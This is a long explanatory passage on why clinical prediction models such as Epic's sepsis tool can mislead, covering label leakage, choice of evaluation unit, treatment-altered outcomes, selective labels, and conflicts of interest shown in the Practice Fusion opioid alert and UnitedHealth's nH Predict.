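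The model's performance also varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the first model did worse where sepsis and other illnesses were more common. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model had low sensitivity in two county emergency departments and suggested that antibiotic orders might be influencing its scores.

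### Label leakage

The first model's inputs included antibiotic orders. This creates label leakage, in which a model uses evidence that clinicians have already recognized the condition or begun treating it.

Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the patients they suspect are much more likely to be labeled septic in the training data, partly because the doctors' orders and diagnoses help determine the label. A model trained on this data will therefore give antibiotic orders a lot of weight, and in use its score will rise after a doctor orders them.

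Suppose a patient's score is 3 at 2:00 pm. At 2:10 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:20 the model takes in the orders, the score jumps to 8, and staff receive an alert. At 3:05 a laboratory result shows organ dysfunction, so the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before 3:05 will record a correct prediction, made 45 minutes early, although the doctor learned nothing from the alert. If the evaluator counts only scores before 2:10, the patient's highest score is 3, and the model has missed the case.

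Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this test on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three cutoff times, again with an alert threshold of six.

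| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it doesn't measure prediction. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is the evidence of leakage. The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers excluded scores from after the blood culture order, and it hardly fell when they did the same for fluids.

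People have sometimes read too much into these results. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, takes the AUROC of 0.87 to mean that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients. That share is the sensitivity, which was 79%. An AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. The commentary also concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology", which is stronger than the evidence allows.

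Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because sepsis is also harder to predict earlier. At the first sign of suspicion, a typical septic patient's record held 22 clinical orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data hurt both models equally, it would account for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop in the Epic model's AUROC, leaving about 0.06 for leakage. This estimate is rough, but leakage probably caused less than half of the drop.

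A study reported by EHRIntelligence also found that the first model's alerts came late. At the model's higher, more accurate thresholds, clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the threshold. A late alert could still prompt a doctor to finish a treatment plan, and in a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, the first model's alerts did speed up antibiotics. The leakage test shows whether a model recognizes sepsis before clinicians do, which is only one of the ways it might help.

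### What improved in the second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company switched its target to Sepsis-3, a definition it said did not exist when it developed the first model. In company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

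The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs still include the drugs a patient has received, so leakage remains possible. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

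| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

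The second version of the model clearly improved on the first, doing better at every site and every threshold. The first version, run in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The comparison somewhat favors the second version, because the researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained to predict, and each site had tuned it, but the gain is too large and consistent to dismiss.

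Leakage also seems to have become a much smaller problem. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Among the septic patients the model flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognizing sepsis.

Copying another hospital's settings is risky. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the cases at Michigan, while Emory could use a threshold of 37.

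The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count result yet, so the researchers discarded those scores and excluded patients who became septic during that time. These excluded patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory.

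Staff at the four systems could see the alerts during the study. An alert might have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who then counted as a Sepsis-3 case, which would have made the model look more accurate. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed from earlier years, so this effect was probably small. They did not test whether patients did better.

### One model, three results

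Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on live patients without showing its scores to clinicians, which avoided the problem of visible alerts. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters from their own hospitals, using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then compared the same scores with all three definitions.

The table includes the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which summarizes positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common the condition is. Random predictions have an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the condition.

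| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| AUPRC, all encounters | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC that random guessing would give | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1, a definition it had not trained on. Its AUPRC was highest for Sepsis-3, and the researchers describe its performance as best for that definition. However, Sepsis-3 cases were also the most common, which alone raises the AUPRC. The AUPRC was about 8 times that of random guessing for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. A vendor or critic could truthfully call the model excellent or mediocre, depending on which figure from this study they quoted.

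The second row of the table probably matters more to a hospital ward than the first. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Giving these people low scores is fairly easy and raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for this group, the model would have flagged 36% of the patients, and about one in five of those flagged would have had sepsis.

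The researchers also repeated the leakage test. For Sepsis-3, removing scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference to the AUROC. This offers little reassurance, because the study used the time of the culture or antibiotics as time zero for Sepsis-3, so there should have been few later scores to remove. SEP-1's time zero doesn't depend on those orders, and its AUROC fell slightly when the later scores were removed.

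Lactate gives a more informative test because it is not part of the Sepsis-3 definition. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still have gained some of its accuracy from doctors' suspicions. But the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which leakage alone would not explain. The filter may have left a group of patients in which sepsis was more common. The researchers concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis. That conclusion is slightly too strong given the lactate result, but the second version still performed much better than the first had at Michigan.

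### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUROCs for all encounters count each hospital stay as one case, usually represented by its highest score. This is called encounter-level or patient-level evaluation. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with alerts as they come. Evaluating each score is called prediction-level evaluation.

Suppose a tool predicts sepsis once an hour for each of two patients. The first becomes septic in hour 12, after scores above the threshold in hours 2, 3 and 10. The second never develops sepsis but has 20 high scores over a four-day stay. If each patient with a high score counts as one alarm, the tool has one true alarm and one false one, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If every high score counts as an alarm, and is correct only when sepsis begins within the next eight hours, then the score in hour 10 is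 correct and the other 22 are false alarms. The positive predictive value is then 1 in 23, or about 4%.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with real patients in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, using the second version of Epic's model without local tuning and with its scores hidden from staff. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them. They used an alert threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

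The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated by patient and 0.62 when calculated by prediction. There were about 6 false alerts for each true one by patient and about 24 by prediction. Both analyses used the same model, patients and definition of sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level figure is too optimistic. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset, a period an evaluator can identify only afterwards, and excludes earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score from the whole stay, but their median stay was only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

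This bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In the earlier Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, which covered only inpatients, septic patients met the definition after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances to reach a high score. This may have lowered the AUROC of Epic's first model, and may help explain how it could fall below 0.5.

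The prediction-level results also vary between studies. Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, well above 0.62. Part of the difference may be that their hospitals had tuned the model. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. High scores and sepsis are both more common soon after arrival, which can raise the AUROC when predictions from all hours are pooled. Comparing patients at the same hour removes this effect.

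The studies agree more closely about false alarms. In the four health systems, at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases by patient, only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one such case. If a high score counted as correct whenever sepsis developed later in the stay, the number would have been only four to eight. Epic has cited the four-system study as independent validation of its current model, according to TechTarget. The AUROCs support that description, but a hospital planning its staffing also needs the figures for the four-hour window.

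The better unit for counting false alarms depends on what happens after a high score. If the score puts the patient on a list that a nurse reviews, as at Duke, it is reasonable to count one false alarm per stay, since the patient is already on the list when the next high score arrives. If each high score interrupts a doctor, counting every prediction is closer to the doctor's experience.

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours and found far fewer alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for the same length of time lowered the prediction-level AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest this happened because patients who later become septic often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting then blocks the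 alert that would have come when sepsis was near.

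## When treatment changes the outcome being predicted

A doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with pneumonia wants to know how likely that patient is to die at home. Hospital records instead show whether past patients died after receiving whatever care their doctors chose. Doctors give the most care to the patients who worry them most, so patients who would be in great danger without treatment can have some of the best recorded outcomes.

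Let Y₀ be the outcome a patient would have without a treatment and Y₁ the outcome with it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. T is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 if not.

recorded outcome = T × Y₁ + (1 − T) × Y₀

Each patient's record contains only one of Y₀ and Y₁. A model trained on these records predicts a mixture of the two, weighted by how often doctors treated similar patients. The doctor wants to know Y₀, or the difference between Y₀ and Y₁.

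Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this mismatch target specification bias. Decision makers usually want to know what would happen if every patient got the same care, but the labels describe what actually happened. The problem can arise even when the label is the outcome doctors care about, such as death, rather than a proxy such as cost, and even when the hospital has recorded every death correctly. It differs from label leakage, in which a model picks up signs that clinicians have already recognized the condition. More data from the same hospital won't help, because the same doctors will have given extra care to the same kinds of patients.

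Tal compares the problem to building clocks. Physicists define the second using an undisturbed cesium atom. No real clock contains one, so they estimate how far each clock's conditions depart from the ideal and allow for the difference. Developers of medical models could likewise state which conditions they want held equal, then estimate how far the records depart from them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

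*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

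The rule was true of the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, gives a second likely reason, which is that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

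Suppose 5% of the asthma patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The model correctly predicts 5%. If a hospital discharged everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, it would send the asthma patients home without the care that had kept their risk low, and four times as many would die. Testing the model beforehand on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger. The asthma patients in that test would also have received intensive care, so the asthma rule would improve the model's results.

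The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to try on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might also have learned to predict a low risk for pregnant women, if aggressive treatment had kept their death rates low. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

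Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on data from 9,847 of the project's patients. It again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and it did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained the lung disease and chest pain results too, but had not confirmed it.

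Caruana and colleagues present the episode as a reason to use models that people can read. Tal considers it an accuracy problem, since readable and opaque models can both have it, and this seems the better diagnosis. Reading the rule helped because the rule contradicted what doctors knew about asthma. They might easily have missed a more plausible rule that was just as wrong. Reading the model also doesn't show what the weight for asthma should be. An expert can set it to zero or make it positive, but if nearly every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records hold little evidence of how many would have died at home.

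### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

Once staff act on a score, it affects who gets treated and can bring about the deaths it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer center that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy near the end of life because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. It then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

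In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumors, 80 survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 30 survive six months if all receive it and 10 if none do. The model predicts that everyone with a slow-growing tumor will survive six months and everyone with a fast-growing one will die.

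| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumors get radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All survivors | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Correct predictions | 75% | 85% |
| AUROC (ties count as half) | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients die. It had predicted death for all of these patients, so each extra death turns a wrong prediction into a correct one. A committee that saw only the accuracy figures would probably keep the tool.

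The paper derives the conditions for this in a simple setting. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, which divides patients into two groups. Before the model's launch, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after launch, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before.

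Suppose doctors treat only the patients with the best predicted outlook, and the treatment would not make either these patients or the others worse. The model will then be self-fulfilling. It will also be harmful if doctors previously treated everyone and the patients who no longer get the treatment would have benefited from it. The proof does not depend on the model's earlier accuracy, so even excellent external validation does not protect against these outcomes.

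Under the same assumptions, a hospital can work out what a change in AUROC means if it knows whom doctors treated before and after.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
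| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table shows that a higher AUROC after launch does not by itself mean a model is helping patients. Few hospitals fit the table exactly, because doctors have usually been treating some patients and not others. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed ones. It would have revealed a change at the cancer center, where a model fitted to the old records would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 10% would survive. Researchers assess calibration much less often than AUROC, though, and good calibration can be a bad sign too. The paper proves that in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has had no effect on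 outcomes, because either doctors treated the same patients as before or the treatment made no difference to the patients whose care changed.

The cancer center is hypothetical, so it is unclear how often self-fulfilling predictions do harm in practice, but the conditions are realistic. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of predictions that change outcomes, gives the example of clinicians withdrawing life-saving treatment because a patient's predicted risk of death is high. Withdrawal makes it harder to learn whether the prediction was right, even if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this problem as central.

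### Alerts that look worse because they work

A successful alert lowers a model's measured accuracy. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, and some of these patients never develop low blood pressure.

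Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop low blood pressure without early treatment, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 30 of those cases. The records then show only 10 cases, so the model's positive predictive value seems to have fallen from 40% to 10%. The apparent drop would be even larger if the treatment had worked better. A hospital that judged the model by this figure might switch it off.

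Retraining the model could be just as bad. The new version would learn from the altered records that such patients have a 10% risk. If that is below the alert threshold, staff would get no warning, and 40 of the next 100 such patients would develop low blood pressure. This is the same error as in the pneumonia model, except that here the tool's success in preventing low blood pressure produced the misleading data.

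When a model is self-fulfilling, retraining makes its error worse. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Patients like this one die without ECMO, and the model, retrained on these deaths, then predicts a 0% chance. ECMO might improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital wouldn't know because it would not have treated any of them.

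Hospitals also retrain models because patients or medical practice have changed, and they can't identify the cause from a falling AUROC alone. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians nearly always follow them and the model seems to be getting less accurate, the reason may be that treatment is preventing the outcomes the model predicts.

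Other proposals try to make the altered data usable. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests giving a new model the earlier prediction as an input. This could improve accuracy dramatically, but the benefit depended heavily on the rule for turning predictions into decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also points to patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome as a source of data. A hospital would have to record which decisions the tool had affected. The patients treated anyway may also be a misleading sample, since some probably looked stronger at the bedside than in the data.

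### Outcomes known only for tested patients

A doctor considering a test wants to know what it would find, but the records contain results only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Researchers call these selective labels. Counting untested patients as healthy makes the label depend on doctors' testing habits. Training only on tested patients avoids that, but it can produce a model that ranks high-risk untested patients below low-risk ones.

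Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this when predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Using data from patients who had undergone catheterization, they further trained three existing ECG models to predict whether a patient received a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.77.

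The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits by patients who had received neither catheterization nor a stress test. Since nobody knew the state of these patients' arteries, they used major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days as the outcome. The AUROCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than chance, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have this kind of disease. Doctors test 40 of those 50 because of worrying symptoms, along with 40 healthy patients, so half of the tested patients with normal ECGs are ill. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 300 of them are ill. Doctors test 900 of these patients without much regard to symptoms, and 30% of those tested are ill. A model trained on the tested patients would predict a higher risk for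 patients with normal ECGs (50%) than for those with abnormal ones (30%). But among the untested patients, about 1% of those with normal ECGs are ill, compared with 30% of those with abnormal ones.

In the researchers' simulations, the ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and the target included disease the ECG could not detect. To see whether the choice of target mattered with real patients, they trained new models on 13,589 people in Chongqing, China, who had all had their heart arteries examined. They trained each model to predict a different diagnosis, then applied all the models to the same untested emergency patients.

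The model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.71. The model for unstable angina, which often doesn't show on one, had an AUROC of 0.31. Among patients in the lowest tenth of the unstable angina model's scores, 34.3% had a cardiovascular event, compared with 5.7% in the highest tenth. A cardiologist might well have chosen to predict all acute coronary syndromes, the broad category that includes both conditions, but a model for that target had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance.

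The 30-day events are only a rough measure of missed heart disease. An abnormal ECG can also reflect poor general health, which might make the blocked-artery model look better and the angina model look worse. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the scores fail in untested patients than that they rank missed heart disease backwards. Training on tested patients doesn't always fail, since the heart attack model that Mullainathan describes did well on a similar check.

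Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In the simulations, weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.38. Weights that also used the other information behind the doctors' decisions raised it to 0.64, but hospitals rarely record all of that information. Training only on disease that the ECG can detect worked equally well for ranking patients, but it requires labels that separate the types of disease.

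### Modeling the treatment or randomizing the tool

A developer can try to predict the outcome under a stated treatment, which is what the doctor wants to know. This is called prediction under intervention. The model estimates E[Y(a) | X], the average outcome for patients with features X if they all received treatment a. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever care such patients received.

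In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built models of this kind for cardiovascular disease, using the records of 4 million people in the UK. In ordinary models, blood pressure drugs often appear to raise the risk of disease, presumably because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. A standard solution is to replace the weight the model learned for the drug with an estimate of the drug's true effect, for example from randomized trials.

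Lowering a patient's predicted risk to account for a drug works at the first visit but can go wrong at the next. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts a drug and returns with a reading of 130. The model lowers the predicted risk once for the drug and again for the better reading, although the drug caused that reading. To avoid counting the benefit twice, Sperrin and colleagues keep using the reading of 140 while the patient is on the drug.

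Fixing weights at their causal values usually makes a model fit the data less well, but here the loss of fit was small. In a version that handled several treatments, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about half a percentage point. The researchers reduced it to a tenth of a point by using an ordinary prediction at the first visit and a causal model for later changes.

The method requires good records of who received which treatment and when. Developers also need estimates of each treatment's effect on the disease that hold for their own patients. If they estimate the effect from ordinary records, they must assume the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. That is a strong assumption in a hospital, where doctors react to things they never write down.

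A randomized trial of the tool needs fewer assumptions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that deploying a prediction is itself a change of policy, so institutions should judge it by its effect on people's outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomized trials, which randomly assign whole units, hospitals or teams to work with or without the model. At the imaginary cancer center, such a trial would have found about 90 survivors per 200 patients with the model and 110 without it, regardless of the AUROC. Developers could also use records from the units without the model for retraining, because the model would not have altered them.

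These trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the care around it may have changed. They also measure the effect of using the tool, not what would happen to each patient without treatment. To learn that for pneumonia patients with asthma, researchers would have to send some of them home at random. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical, so the correction for asthma has to come from what doctors already know about the disease.

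## Whose goals a tool serves

A hospital that can reliably estimate what a treatment would do for each patient must still decide which patients, costs or targets to put first, and the people involved often disagree. At Duke, clinicians wanted fewer deaths from sepsis, leaders also wanted a better SEP-1 score, and the nurses who watched the patient list needed a manageable workload. The care program that ranked patients by cost was supposed to help sick people and save money. Outside the hospital, software vendors want sales, drug companies want prescriptions and insurers want lower costs.

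Many of these goals overlap. Preventing a hospital stay, for example, is good for the patient and saves the insurer money. When the goals conflict, whoever designs or pays for the tool strongly influences its target, threshold and wording, and the clinician who reads the output may not know who that was.

### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave medical practices free health record software that tens of thousands of clinicians used. Part of its income came from drug companies, which paid it to add alerts to the software. In January 2020, it admitted taking a kickback from an opioid manufacturer for one of these alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal criminal charge, reconstructs the deal from the two companies' emails and presentations, and calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, the maker of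 OxyContin, later agreed in its *Settlement Agreement* with the department to plead guilty to a conspiracy involving its payments to Practice Fusion.

Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013. They considered a tool to check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including any history of substance abuse, but did not pursue it. By March 2015 the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling as doctors became more cautious, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could counter the trend. Purdue wanted to reach patients who had never taken an opioid and patients on immediate-release opioids, who might switch to its extended-release products. Extended-release opioids release the drug slowly over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose.

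One version of Practice Fusion's sales model predicted 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the predicted return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Purdue's summary listed an "increase in ERO prescribing", meaning extended-release opioids, as the measure of success. The marketing budgets of three opioid brands shared the $959,700 cost.

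The finished product had three alerts. The first encouraged clinicians to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients with a chronic pain diagnosis, or with at least two scores of 4 or more in three months. The third directed the clinician to write a follow-up plan and supplied an alphabetical menu of ten entries. One entry, "Opioid Therapy," listed extended-release drugs in brackets beside short-acting ones. Purdue's marketing staff helped make these choices. One marketer, who was not a physician and had no expertise in treating pain, proposed a box for recording that the doctor had started an extended-release opioid, because it might prompt the doctor to reconsider the treatment.

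The alert would have looked "innocuous enough" to a doctor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). An official quality measure already called for doctors to assess pain and plan follow-up, and the alert's menu named no brand. But its options included extended-release opioids for patients with moderate pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid. Four months before the launch, the CDC had advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken opioids daily for at least a week. Physicians at both companies read that guideline and approved the alert without incorporating it.

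The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and fired more than 230 million times. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and prosecutors attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to it. The prosecutors did not explain why some clinicians received the alert and others did not, which makes the estimate hard to check.

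The companies presented the results more favorably in public. They reported in a conference poster that the share of care plans recording opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. However, clinicians who received the alert were recording thousands more care plans each month than those who did not. If the monthly total rose from 2,000 plans to 7,000, for example, the number that included opioids would rise from 662 to 1,414 despite that drop in share. The poster did not include an analysis of actual prescriptions.

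Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the opioid alert, and the company admitted the facts of that case. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts and about false statements to get the software certified. The civil claims remain allegations except for the conduct the company admitted. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case on conditions that required Practice Fusion to publish documents about the scheme and get an independent body's approval before using any sponsored alert.

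The cost model and the Practice Fusion alert both worked against patients' interests. The cost model's developers seem to have made an honest mistake, and they helped test a better target once they knew of it. But the people who set the alert's objective wanted the result they got, so more accurate targeting would only have made the alert more effective at increasing opioid sales.

A deliberate conflict is also harder to find by asking what a tool is for. Under the contract between the two companies, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage use of Purdue's products. But a summary of their first design call listed increasing prescriptions of those products as the primary goal. A clinic that checked only the stated purpose would have found nothing wrong. To find the conflict, it needed to know who had paid for the alert, who had edited it and what the sponsor counted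 as success.

### Forecasting when a patient can go home

The dispute over nH Predict is less clear-cut, because shorter stays can be good for patients as well as for their insurer. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to many older Americans. Medicare pays these plans a set amount per member, so a plan saves money on each day in a nursing facility that it doesn't cover.

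UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how nH Predict works. The tool uses data from similar past patients to estimate how much function a patient will regain, how long the stay will last and what help the patient will need afterwards. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the estimates to plan for discharge and to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay still qualifies for coverage. Coordinators can approve more days but can't refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who, according to the company, apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

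Patients and the families of patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians to deny care. They also allege that the company knew the model had a "90% error rate" (Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026), but no court has tested that figure. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

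For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator would have almost no room to disagree with the forecast if managers applied the goal to each patient, and more if they applied it as an average across many patients. Either way, the goal would tend to make the forecasts self-fulfilling. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the company said that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

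The strongest public evidence of a change comes from a Senate investigation in October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding doesn't separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and procedures, which arrived at the same time, or show how many of the additional denials were wrong. Medicare covers a nursing facility only for patients who need daily skilled care that they can't practically get elsewhere, so some patients could properly have gone home sooner.

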